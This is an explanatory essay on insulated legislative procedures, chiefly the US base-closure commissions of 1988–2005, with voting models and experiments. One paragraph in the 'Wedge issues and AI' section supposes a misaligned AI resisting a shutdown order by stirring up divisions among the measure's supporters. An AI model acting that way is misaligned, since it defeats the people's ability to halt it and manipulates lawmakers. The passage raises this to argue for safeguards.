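# Insulated decision procedures: base-closure commissions, up-or-down votes and emergency AI measures

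## What an insulated decision procedure is and what it is meant to prevent

An insulated decision procedure is a method of lawmaking in which a small body drafts a proposal and the legislature must accept or reject it whole, usually by a fixed date. Legislators cannot amend the proposal, hold it in committee indefinitely or talk until the time runs out. The best-known example is Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC), which the United States used to choose military bases to close in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. Congress has set up similar procedures for trade agreements and for cutting the budget deficit. France has a stronger version in Article 49.3 of its constitution, which lets a government pass a bill without a vote on the bill itself.

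In an insulated decision procedure, legislators vote on a package, a set of measures they must accept or reject together. The vote is up-or-down, on the text without amendments. The procedure is meant to prevent legislators' separate interests from blocking a result that most of them want, which can happen in many ways in ordinary lawmaking.

### The ordinary path of a bill

A bill becomes US law when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, describes each step. First the bill goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair picks the few that get attention. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it by leaving it off the agenda. If the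 committee takes up the bill, members vote on amendments and may replace the whole text before a majority sends it on.

In the House, leaders of the majority party generally decide which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills pass under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote of those voting. For most others, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, proposes the terms of debate. It can propose an open rule, which allows amendments, but it typically allows only amendments it has picked beforehand, or none at all under a closed rule. A House majority can therefore restrict debate and amendments on its own floor whenever it chooses, but it can't do so in the Senate.

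The Senate has no time limit on debate for most questions, including whether to take up a bill. A senator can place a "hold" on a bill by warning the majority leader of an objection, which denies the bill the quick route to the floor. A group of senators can also filibuster, prolonging debate to delay or prevent a vote. To end a filibuster, sixteen senators must sign a motion for cloture. Two days of session later, three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, must agree to the motion, and up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but 41 senators can keep the bill from reaching it. Until cloture, amendments usually need not concern the bill's subject, so a senator can offer an immigration proposal as an amendment to a bill about bridges.

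If the second chamber changes the text, the two chambers must agree on one version, either by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to write a compromise. Neither chamber can amend that compromise, though senators can filibuster it. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain a veto against the other 66.

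According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or “Fast-Track” Legislative Procedures* (2015), most members of Congress consider the slow and selective legislative process a virtue because it guards against new laws that nobody has properly examined. The case for an exception is strongest where members want the whole result but cannot resist changing parts of it.

### Why no base closed

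Military bases are the standard example. The United States had roughly 3,800 of them in 1990, and there was broad agreement that many could close without harming national security. Closing a base hurts one district badly, while the savings are spread thinly across all taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* traces the deadlock to that imbalance, which gave members of Congress strong reasons to form coalitions and protect one another's bases. Political scientists call this vote trading logrolling.

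Legislators may abandon a plan that would benefit all their districts. Suppose five legislators each have a base in their district. Closing any one base saves every district 3 and costs the base's own district 10. If all five close, each district gains 15 and loses 10, ending up 5 ahead. But three of the legislators, a majority, can agree to spare their own bases and close the other two, which gains each of the three districts 6. The two losers can then tempt one of the three away with a better offer. A cautious member, unsure of staying on the winning side, may prefer a pact that spares every base, even though no district gains anything from it.

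For years Congress let the executive branch choose which bases to close. According to Time's *Biting The Bullet*, the Pentagon disposed of hundreds of installations on its own authority between 1961 and 1977. Members came to suspect that presidents used closures to reward friends and punish opponents. Representative Richard Armey, who later sponsored a bill for a closure commission, complained that administrations of both parties had used the threat of closure to win votes in Congress. In 1975 the Air Force tried to shut Loring Air Force Base in northern Maine. The state's Republican congressman, William Cohen, joined the Democratic House majority leader, Tip O'Neill, in a campaign to make the Pentagon study the environmental impact before it closed any base, and Loring stayed open.

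Congress then tried to write permanent limits on closures into law. President Ford vetoed one attempt, and the two branches reached an uneasy compromise in 1977, as Schlossberg recounts in *How Congress Cleared the Bases*. That compromise is now section 2687 in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It originally covered bases with 500 or more civilian jobs, and Congress lowered the threshold to 300 the next year. Since Congress rewrote the section in 1985, the secretary of defense has had to announce each closure as part of the annual budget request, with an evaluation of its fiscal, local economic, budgetary, environmental, strategic and operational consequences. The Pentagon must then wait 30 legislative days or 60 calendar days, whichever is longer, before it does anything irrevocable. The president can bypass these requirements by certifying that national security or a military emergency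 makes the closure necessary.

Section 2687 worked by delaying closures, though it does not forbid them or require Congress to approve them. Schlossberg, a former Pentagon lawyer, explains that opponents could sue over the environmental review or the adequacy of any required study. The environmental review alone took an estimated 10 to 18 months without a lawsuit, and a well-framed suit could add years. The delay gave the town time to rouse its representatives. In a May 1979 letter to President Carter, printed in the Congressional Record, a senator objected to a planned reduction at Loring, arguing that the Air Force had not done the analysis that section 2687 required.

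According to the Congressional Research Service, no major base closed between 1977 and 1991. Tilghman (2025), in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, writes that the law "effectively halted" the Pentagon's ability to close domestic bases unilaterally. The Pentagon could still close sites below the law's threshold, and some members of Congress argued at the time that closures were going on without any new law. The law was also not the only reason major closures stopped. The armed forces began to shrink only late in the Reagan years, so the Pentagon probably had less reason to press for closures during much of the period.

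A later attempt, in January 1990, is better evidence of the obstacle because the Pentagon did want closures. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney announced a list under the old procedure. The law required him to submit it with the budget request, which he had not done, and Democrats objected that most of the closures were in their districts. The closures did not go ahead. Congress had used a different method once, in 1988, with an independent commission and a vote on the entire list, and it returned to that method later in 1990.

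### The five parts of the design

The core of an insulated decision procedure is what Congress calls an expedited procedure, a set of statutory rules that set deadlines, limit debate and usually bar amendments for one kind of measure. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* stresses that such rules guarantee a chance to vote, not that the measure will pass. An insulated procedure also specifies who writes the measure and what happens if it lacks a majority. It has five parts.

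- The drafter writes the package. Since members can only say yes or no, the drafter has far more influence than the sponsor of an ordinary bill. A person or body that decides which proposal comes to the vote is an agenda setter, and formal models of voting work out how much power that position carries.
- The ban on amendments stops members from striking out their own base or adding an unrelated proposal.
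- The deadline forces the measure out of committee and on to a vote. Without one, opponents who cannot change the text can simply wait.
- The default is what takes effect if the legislature votes no or does nothing. For an ordinary bill, it is the law as it already stands.
- The off-switch is the legislature's power to suspend or abolish the procedure. Each house of Congress remains free to "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" expedited rules, in the words of the Congressional Research Service, because the constitution lets each house make its own rules.

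Lawmakers have set these parts very differently in four procedures. The text of the 1990 base-closure law appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The rules for trade agreements, known as fast track and later as trade promotion authority, are in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*. The U.S. Congress set the rules for the joint deficit committee that the press named the supercommittee in the Budget Control Act of 2011. The fourth procedure is Article 49.3 of the French constitution of 1958.

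| Part | BRAC (1990 law) | Trade fast track | 2011 supercommittee | Article 49.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Independent commission, starting from the Pentagon's list | President | Members of both houses | Government |
| Amendments | None | None | None | None once the prime minister invokes the article |
| Deadline | 45 days to disapprove | 45 days in committee, then a vote within 15 | Committee vote by 23 November 2011, both houses by 23 December | 24 hours to file a no-confidence motion |
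| Default | Bases close | No change to US law | Automatic spending cuts | Bill passes |
| Off-switch | Either house can change the rules, but stopping the closures takes a law | Either house can withdraw the guaranteed vote | Either house could change the rules | Constitutional amendment; a no-confidence vote stops only the bill, and topples the government |

Under BRAC, once the president sent the commission's list to Congress, the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval, which had to pass both houses and which the president could veto. A president who supported the list could therefore save it with just over a third of the votes in one house. The need for both houses to agree and the threat of a veto ordinarily protect existing law, but under BRAC they protected the commission's list. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)*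 (2019) explains that when a trade agreement requires changes in US law, the United States can carry it out only by enacting legislation. Under fast track, such an agreement therefore needed a majority in each house and failed if Congress did not act.

The default also determines who gains when a house suspends its special voting rules. Without the fast-track rules, a trade bill loses its guaranteed vote and can fail without one, like any other bill. Suspending the BRAC rules takes away members' guaranteed vote on disapproval, and the bases close anyway. The House partly did this in September 2005 with a special rule that restricted the motion to take up a disapproval resolution, though it still debated one that October.

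Small gaps in the other parts can undo the whole design. In 1997 and 1998, committees in both houses reported trade bills that applied the complete fast-track rules to trade agreements. For certain related resolutions, the bills limited debate and barred amendments but provided no way to force a resolution out of committee. The Congressional Research Service judged the omission very likely deliberate, since it let the committees kill any resolution they disliked. The supercommittee's procedure failed for a different reason. Its members never agreed on a bill, as Budget Counsel's *Budget Control Act of 2011* records, so the rules that would have protected the bill on the floor were never used.

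### Wedge issues and AI

Local interests divided the supporters of base closures without anyone planning it. Opponents of a measure can also divide its supporters on purpose by raising a wedge issue, which is a question that splits a coalition whose members agree on the main matter. For example, supporters of a new railway may disagree about whether its builders must hire union labour, so an opponent of the railway has reason to raise the question, even one who does not care about unions. A ban on amendments keeps such disagreements from changing the text, though it does not stop them.

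The same tactic could matter for emergency measures on artificial intelligence, such as an order to halt the training of a dangerous system or to shut one down. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might try to prevent the shutdown, and so might a company or a government that profits from the system. It could be enough to get the measure's supporters fighting over which firms to exempt, who should pay or whether national rules should override local ones, until each faction preferred delay to the other's version. This could work even if a majority still believed the danger was real. Whether AI systems are persuasive enough to do this themselves is an empirical question, but human lobbyists could do it without them. An insulated procedure would settle such details in the draft and have legislators vote yes or no on it by a set date. It would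 protect a badly drafted measure in the same way, and anyone hoping to shape the text would need to win over only the drafters.

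## How a ban on amendments changes the outcome

Banning amendments can save a bill that most legislators want, but it can also force through a version that most of them would have changed. Political scientists have worked out both effects with small models of voting and checked some of the results against congressional votes, school budgets and laboratory experiments.

### How an amendment can kill a bill

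Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering a bill, x. A member proposes adding a provision, w, which would turn the bill into x+w. If the bill fails, the status quo, q, stays in force. The members belong to three factions, which rank the outcomes differently.

| Faction | Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | x+w | x | q |
| B | 35 | x | q | x+w |
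| C | 30 | q | x+w | x |

Factions A and B both prefer x to q, so in a straight vote the bill passes by 70 to 30. Under an open rule, however, the legislature votes first on the amendment to add w. A wants w for its own sake, and C opposes the bill but dislikes it less with w, so together they pass the amendment by 65 to 35. In the final vote, between x+w and q, B votes no with C because it cannot accept w. The amended bill fails by 35 to 65, so C, the smallest faction, gets its first choice, q, even though the original bill had 70 supporters.

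Political scientists call w a killer amendment because it wins a majority but makes the amended bill fail. This can happen when majorities prefer the bill (x) to the status quo (q), the status quo to the amended bill (x+w), and the amended bill to the original. Finocchiaro and Jenkins explain in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* that such a cycle normally requires a second issue, such as a wedge issue. No cycle arises if members disagree only about how far a bill should go and each votes for the option closer to their own position. Under a closed rule, members never vote on w, and x passes by 70 to 30.

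Faction A could also save the bill under an open rule. If its members look ahead, they can see that x+w will fail, so the vote on the amendment is in effect a choice between x and q. They prefer x, so they should vote against w even though they like it. The amendment then fails by 30 to 70 and the bill passes. Voting against one's preference at an early stage to get a better final result is called strategic voting. Only 16 of A's 35 members need to switch for the amendment to lose, by 49 to 51.

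Members may be afraid to switch. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, treated legislators as acting in two arenas at once, the chamber, where only the result matters, and the electorate, where voters may also judge the position a member took on each vote. A member of A who votes against w must persuade supporters of w that this was the way to help them, which requires them to follow the order of votes and trust the member's account of it, while a rival candidate need only point out that the member voted against w. Finocchiaro and Jenkins add that the danger is greatest on issues that voters care about strongly and understand immediately.

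### The Powell amendment

The most famous case is a 1956 bill that, according to *Time*, offered $1.6 billion to help build 300,000 public school classrooms over four years. Two years earlier, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court had ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democratic congressman from Manhattan, proposed denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions.

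The House adopted Powell's amendment on 5 July 1956 by 225 votes to 192, according to *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Voteview also records that the House voted 262 to 158 the same day against replacing the bill with the Eisenhower administration's school programme. The amended bill then failed by 194 to 224.

William Riker, the political scientist who made the case famous, argued that the amendment had defeated a majority in favour of school aid. On this reading, faction A was the northern Democrats, who wanted both school aid and desegregation. Faction B was the southern Democrats, who wanted the money but not on Powell's terms. Faction C was the conservative Republicans who opposed federal aid to schools. Time's contemporary report also blamed the Democrats' split over race and the Republicans' opposition to federal aid.

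Other scholars doubted that most southern Democrats had ever supported the bill. The House never took a final vote on the unamended version, so the official record doesn't show how they would have voted. But party leaders had privately asked members how they would vote and kept counts, which Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues later found. The counts listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily. This is probably the best evidence that the amendment killed the bill, although members sometimes promise their leaders votes they do not expect to have to cast.

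Scholars also disagree about why more northern Democrats did not vote strategically. Riker later argued that their constituents would not have tolerated it. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, objected that when the same issues came up again in 1957, the legislators who had not voted strategically in 1956 now did, opposing the desegregation amendment to protect school aid. This is strong evidence against the claim that voters made strategic voting impossible. It does not show that the amendment was harmless in 1956, and members may have changed tactics because they had seen the first bill fail.

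### How often it happens

Killer amendments seem to be rare. Wilkerson (1999), in *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, traced 76 alleged examples from 1993 to 1996 and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004, when the House defeated 134 measures on final passage. In 26 of those cases, it had first adopted an amendment by recorded vote. The researchers then checked whether a second issue had divided members and whether coalitions had shifted between the amendment vote and final passage, and they read contemporary accounts of the most likely cases. At most five looked like true killer amendments, including Powell's.

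One of the other four was probably a 1974 sugar bill. The House added provisions on field workers' pay, which seem to have reduced Republican support, and the bill failed by 175 to 209. Another was a 1983 spending bill. The House added a ban on using health-benefit funds for abortions unless the mother's life was in danger, and liberal Democrats who would otherwise have supported the bill abandoned it.

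These counts miss some of the damage, because leaders who expect a killer amendment may keep the bill off the floor or make a deal with the amendment's sponsor, and neither shows up in the recorded votes. The House also began to restrict amendments much more often. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) cites the political scientist Barbara Sinclair's finding that restrictive rules covered 15 per cent of House bills in 1977–78 and 66 per cent by 1991–92. All the likely killer amendments that Finocchiaro and Jenkins found date from before the mid-1980s, when party leaders had less control over the floor.

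Even so, the 76 amendments Wilkerson studied did reach Congress in the 1990s, and none of them killed a bill. A ban on amendments probably saves few bills from being killed this way. It matters more for packages like the base-closure list, which members would take apart even if no opponent were using amendments to defeat it.

### How much power the drafter gains

A ban on amendments also strengthens the drafter. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much an agenda setter gains from making a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

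In a simple model, the strictness of a safety rule is a number on a scale, with higher numbers being stricter. Each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 4. If members can amend freely, the rule should end up at 4, because a majority prefers 4 to any other number.

Now suppose that members cannot amend, and that the setter wants the strictest rule possible. If the default is 0, the median member, who prefers 4, will accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is. Everyone who wants a stricter rule than the median member will also prefer 8 to 0. The setter can win a majority for any proposal up to 8, assuming that members vote yes when they are indifferent. At 8 the median member is no better off than if the proposal had failed.

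If the default is −4, perhaps because the existing safety rule is about to expire, the median member is 8 steps away from it, and the setter can now pass any proposal up to 12. In general, if the median member wants m and the default is a lower number q, the limit is 2m − q. Each one-step drop in the default therefore lets the setter go one step further. If the default is already 4 or more, no stricter proposal can pass, because a majority would rather keep the default.

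A bad default matters only if the setter wants to exploit it. A setter who wants 6 can get 6 under either default and has no reason to propose 12. The danger comes from setters whose aims are unknown or far from the median member's.

Romer and Rosenthal tested the theory on school budgets in Oregon, where school boards had to ask local voters to approve any budget above a legal limit. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. In many districts it was zero, so voters who rejected the board's budget risked leaving their schools with no local money. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that boards in those districts would win larger budgets than boards with a generous limit.

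In 1987 Oregon changed the default, the budget that applies if voters reject a school board's proposal, to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. The boards still controlled the proposal, so the result helps isolate the effect of a better default.

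Some agenda setters ask for less than they could get. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined budget votes in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest budget voters would accept, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

The theory also suggests that a reform meant to control spending could increase it. In the 1970s members of Congress proposed zero-base budgeting, in which lawmakers would periodically review each programme as if its budget started from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could help agencies whose work was too important to stop. If the only alternative to an inflated defence budget is no defence budget, most legislators will vote for the inflated one. Congress faced harsh default outcomes when it voted on the bank rescue in 2008 and when it set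 up the supercommittee in 2011.

### When members can wait for another proposal

Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model get only one proposal, but legislators can often reject a draft and wait for a better one, which should force the drafter to offer more. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1989.

In their model, n legislators divide a fixed benefit worth 1, such as a construction budget. The legislature picks a member at random to propose a division. Under a closed rule, everyone votes on the proposal immediately. If a majority accepts, bargaining ends. If not, the legislature picks another proposer at random, and the delay reduces the benefit's value. The discount factor, d, is the fraction of the value that remains after each delay, so if d is 0.9, each delay destroys a tenth of the value.

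Before anyone knows who will propose, all members have the same prospects, so each expects 1/n on average. A member who votes no has to wait a round for those prospects, which makes them worth d/n. A member will therefore vote yes to any share of at least d/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 other votes for a majority, pays each of those members exactly d/n, gives nothing to the rest, and keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n).

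With three legislators and d at 0.9, the proposer needs one partner and offers that partner 0.9/3, or 0.3. The proposer keeps 0.7 and the third member gets nothing. If the legislators don't mind delay, so that d is 1, the proposer still keeps two-thirds. In a larger legislature the proposer's share is somewhat smaller, but it never falls below half. If a rejected package is gone for good and leaves everyone with nothing, d is 0 and the proposer can keep everything, which is the Romer and Rosenthal result in another form.

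Under an open rule, a second member chosen at random can either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment. If that member offers an amendment, members choose between the two versions, and the winner faces the same process in the next round. Because the proposer does not know who the second member will be, offering good shares to more members makes an amendment less likely, but it leaves less for the proposer. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that open rules produce more equal divisions and more delay.

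Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, argue that the delays can be much longer than Baron and Ferejohn thought. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that anyone who wanted to amend a proposal would also vote against it. But a member might prefer to amend a proposal and still vote for it to avoid further delay. The proposer can therefore win the final vote while giving only a few members enough to stop them amending. With 51 members who lose almost nothing by waiting, only 7 of the other 50 would let the proposal go to a vote. Agreement then takes about six extra rounds on average, compared with one in the earlier model. The proposer keeps about 27 per cent of the benefit, compared with 51 per cent under a closed rule.

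The advantage of a closed rule depends on how much of the benefit each round of delay destroys. If delay destroys almost nothing, the open rule's extra rounds do little harm. If each round destroys half the benefit, the open rule wastes two-thirds of it on average, and every member can expect to do better under a closed rule. But if a single round would destroy 98 per cent, members reach agreement at once under either rule. Under the open rule, the proposer then wins everyone's support by giving each of the others 1 per cent and keeps half the benefit. Under the closed rule, the proposer keeps 99 per cent. Extreme urgency is therefore not enough, in this model, to justify a ban on amendments. However, the model assumes that delay hurts every member, and an opponent who gains from delay would have reason to keep proposing amendments.

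Britz and Gersbach also found that small legislatures reach fairer agreements with less delay under an open rule. They suggest that a small committee representing the whole legislature negotiate under an open rule. The legislature would then vote on the committee's proposal without amendments. The 2011 supercommittee was set up roughly this way.

### Open and closed rules in the laboratory

Frechette and colleagues tested Baron and Ferejohn's model with students from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Groups of five divided $25 by majority vote. Four groups used a closed rule and four an open rule. Most groups played 15 rounds of bargaining, and the players got new identity numbers each round so that they could not build alliances. Whenever a proposal failed or a player amended it, the money shrank by a fifth. At the end, the researchers paid the players their earnings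 from four rounds picked at random, plus a $5 fee.

The table compares the model's predictions with the results. The shares from the experiment are averages for the proposals that passed.

| Outcome | Closed rule, model | Closed rule, experiment | Open rule, model | Open rule, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-largest share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
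| Passed in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The rules differed in the predicted direction, with proposers taking more under the closed rule and delays more common under the open rule. Players also learned to exclude others when amendments were impossible. In the last five elections, 65 per cent of proposals under the closed rule gave two players almost nothing, compared with 4 per cent under the open rule.

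However, proposers took far less than the model predicted. Players always voted against a first-round share below $4 and almost always accepted $5 or more, apparently because $5 was an equal share of the $25. Voters paid little attention to what the others received, so three players who each got a decent share would usually pass a proposal that left the other two with nothing.

The researchers then ran a second experiment to see whether practice would bring the results closer to the model. It had 25 elections under a closed rule, and one participant in each group secretly followed instructions to make greedier proposals. In the last three elections, proposers asked for $12.05 on average, compared with $9.22 at the end of the first experiment. But when these secretly instructed participants offered partners $4 or $4.50, close to the model's prediction, none of the partners accepted.

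Professional politicians may behave differently from students dividing $25, because they bargain over billions, have expert staff and more experience, and will meet one another again. But Frechette and colleagues note a similar pattern in coalition governments, where parties share out ministries more evenly than the model predicts. A closed rule probably shifts benefits towards the drafter and the drafter's allies, but by less than the formula predicts, because people will reject an offer they find insulting even when it would leave them better off.

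### Why a majority might accept a closed rule

A closed rule strengthens the drafter, so a majority needs a reason to adopt one. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel offered a reason in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987). Legislators often do not know what a law will do. A committee can find out, but this takes considerable effort, and its members may not bother if the rest of the chamber will use their findings to write a different bill. A closed rule rewards them for the work by letting them shape the result.

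In a simplified version of the argument, a law's effect equals the number written in it plus an unknown shift, which is equally likely to be +3 or −3. The current law has 0 written in it. The median member wants the final effect to be 0, and the committee wants it to be 2. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the effect and its target. If nobody studies the problem, the effect will be 3 or −3, so the median member's loss is 9. The committee misses its target by 1 or 5, for an average loss of 13. Studying the problem would reveal the shift but add 10 to the committee's loss.

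- Under an open rule, the chamber would use the committee's findings to bring the effect to exactly 0. The committee would still be 2 away from its target, with a loss of 4. Its loss would have fallen by only 9, which is not worth a cost of 10, so it does no study.
- Under a closed rule, the committee can write a bill with an effect of exactly 2. Its loss falls from 13 to 0, so the study is worth the cost. The median member accepts the bill, because a loss of 4 is better than the 9 expected from the current law.

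The median member gives up control over the text and ends up better off, but only if the committee's aims are close enough to the chamber's. If the committee wanted an effect of 3 or more, it could write a bill that left the median member no better off than under current law. The argument is also weaker for a commission whose members and staff are paid to study the question whether or not amendments are allowed.

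In the House, most rules restricting amendments need majority approval for each bill, which gives members near the middle leverage. According to *The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias*, the majority party often wins their votes by making concessions on which amendments to allow. A statute that bans amendments in advance removes much of this leverage, because the ban is already in place when the drafter starts work.

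### Packages and vote trading

Logrolling depends on legislators keeping promises. If two members agree to support each other's projects and the votes are a month apart, the one whose project passes first can break the deal. Putting both projects in one package prevents this, since neither can pass without the other.

The result may be wasteful. Suppose North and South each want a dam, while a third district, East, wants neither. Each dam is worth 8 to its own district and costs every district 3 in taxes. The total cost of 9 is more than the benefit of 8, and in separate votes each dam loses by two to one. In a single package, North and South each receive 8 and pay 6, so each gains 2 and votes yes. East pays 6 and gets nothing. The package passes, although the three districts together are 2 worse off.

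Under an open rule, East can propose removing North's dam. South would gain 5 from having only its own dam, so it may be tempted to agree. But North would then have no reason to support the rest of the bill, and it would fail. The same tactic killed the good bill in the 100-member example, and South can defeat it the same way, by looking ahead and keeping its promise. A closed rule protects the bad bargain by preventing East from offering the amendment. Frechette and colleagues cite a 1991 argument by Baron that open rules tend to produce less wasteful local spending than closed rules do.

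Base closures are the opposite case. In the earlier example of five bases, the wasteful bargain was to keep them all open, and a single vote on all five prevents that bargain.

The effect of a package therefore depends on how its contents were chosen. Legislators who need one another's votes are likely to fill it with their own projects. A commission that applies a fixed test, such as military value, has less reason to do so, although lobbyists may try to influence the commission instead. The default also matters, because a drafter who needs a majority to vote yes may add favours to win it. The commission under the 1990 base-closure law needed no such majority, so it could leave many members unhappy without offering them favours.

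## How the base-closure commissions worked, 1988 to 2005

Congress tried a simple form of the base-closure commission in 1988. In 1990 it passed a more elaborate law, which governed the rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995. It revived that law with some changes for a last round in 2005.

### The first commission

Frank Carlucci, President Reagan's last secretary of defense, saw a chance to close bases between the November 1988 election and the January 1989 inauguration. As Schlossberg recounts, Carlucci set up a commission under existing law in May 1988 without waiting for Congress. In October, Congress passed a law that gave the commission's list legal force. The twelve commissioners, all chosen by Carlucci, reported on 29 December. They proposed closing 86 bases and realigning 59 others, which meant moving some of their units or work elsewhere. Carlucci accepted the list a week later. Neither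 he nor Congress could remove individual bases from it.

Critics complained that the 1988 commission had been partisan. One of its members, the former senator Thomas Eagleton, accused the Navy of "stonewalling", according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the 1990 law, the president, rather than the secretary of defense, would nominate the eight commissioners, after consulting congressional leaders of both parties about six of them, and the Senate would confirm them. At most a third of the staff could be on loan from the Pentagon, and closure rounds would take place only in years without a federal election. The law also had the Pentagon write the first draft of the closure list, whereas the 1988 commission had drawn up its own.

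### How the commission reached its list

Before naming any base, the Pentagon had to publish a force-structure plan, which forecast the threats the country would face and the forces it would need. It also had to publish the criteria it would use to choose bases. It released draft criteria in November 1990, took public comments and issued the final version in February 1991. Congress then had a month to reject them and did not.

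Four of the eight criteria concerned military value, such as a base's usefulness to the forces and its room for expansion in a war. One compared savings with costs, and the other three covered the local economy, local infrastructure and the environment. For 2005 Congress wrote very similar criteria into law and told the secretary to put military value first, as the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) explains. That year's force-structure plan had to cover the next 20 years. The secretary also had to certify that another round was necessary, and did so in March 2004 after the Department of Defense estimated that it had 24 per cent more capacity than it needed.

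The secretary then sent the commission a list of proposed closures and realignments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how the Pentagon had chosen the bases. In 1991 the auditors found the Army's choices well supported and the Air Force's adequately documented. The Navy's records were so poor that the auditors could not judge the relative value of its bases. Congress later required officials to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the information they gave the commission was accurate and complete.

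The commissioners held public hearings and visited bases. One commissioner put the number of bases visited in 1995 at between 70 and 80. The commission could change a Pentagon recommendation only if it departed substantially from the force-structure plan or the criteria. In 1991, for example, the Army wanted to close Fort McClellan in Alabama, but the base had the world's only indoor site for training with live chemical agents, which the other services and 24 foreign allies also used. The commission kept it open that year and again in 1993, but agreed to close it in 1995 after the Army presented a revised plan.

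Adding a base to the closure list was more contentious than removing one. Most of the 1991 commissioners thought they had no power to propose a closure that the secretary of defense had not. Congress then amended the law to allow it, provided the commission gave at least 30 days' public notice and held hearings. In 1993 the commission considered 70 more bases but made few changes. For the 2005 round, Congress required that seven of the nine commissioners vote for an addition and that at least two visit the base first. A simple majority could still remove a base from the list. Communities whose bases were not on the Pentagon's list could therefore feel fairly safe.

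### The president's choice and the 45 days

The president could approve the commission's list as a whole or send it back with reasons, though no president ever sent one back. If he had, the commission would have had to submit a revised list, and a second rejection would have ended the round.

President Clinton came closest to rejecting a commission's list in 1995. The commission had voted to close McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento and the maintenance depot at Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio, neither of which the Pentagon had proposed closing. The two closures threatened about 23,000 civilian jobs in states that mattered to his re-election, according to the political scientist Kenneth Mayer in *The Limits of Delegation* (1999), published by the Cato Institute. Clinton could not remove the two bases from the list, so the Pentagon proposed hiring private contractors to do much of the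 same work at the same sites, and Clinton then approved the list. The ban on amendments kept the list intact, but the administration could still soften its effects when carrying it out.

Once the president sent the list to Congress, lawmakers had 45 days, not counting recesses of more than three days, to enact a joint resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) describes the timetable. A member had to introduce the resolution within ten days, in wording fixed by the law. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee had until the twentieth day to report it, and if the committee did nothing, the resolution went to the floor. Any member could then move to take it up, and could try again if the motion failed. Debate lasted two hours at most, and then the chamber voted. These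 rules prevented a hostile committee chair from blocking the resolution and senators from filibustering it.

If both houses had passed a resolution rejecting the list, the president would probably have vetoed it, because he had approved the same list only weeks before. Opponents would then have needed two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. The special rules did not guarantee a vote on an override, and opponents had to finish before the 45 days ran out.

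### The five rounds

The table gives the results of each round. In each vote, the first figure is the number of members who wanted to reject the closures. The figures for major closures in 1988 and 1991 come from Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures*. The Congressional Research Service counts 28 major closures in 1995 and 98 across the first four rounds. Subtracting the other three rounds from that total leaves 28 for 1993. For 2005, the vote comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 548* (2005), and the other figures come from the House Armed Services Committee's report on the resolution.

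| Round | Major closures | What the commission did with the Pentagon's list | Vote on disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | Wrote its own list | House, 18 April 1989: 43–381 |
| 1991 | 26 | Accepted most of it, but kept four bases open and realigned two instead of closing them | House, 30 July 1991: 60–364 |
| 1993 | 28 | Made few changes | Senate, 20 September 1993: 12–83 |
| 1995 | 28 | Changed several Air Force proposals and added McClellan and the Kelly depot | House, 8 September 1995: 75–343 |
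| 2005 | 21 of the 33 the Pentagon proposed | Accepted 119 of 190 recommendations unchanged (63%) and another 45 with amendments (24%) | House, 27 October 2005: 85–324 |

The Pentagon defined a major base differently in 2005, so the last figure is not strictly comparable. *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment* counts 121 major closures across all five rounds.

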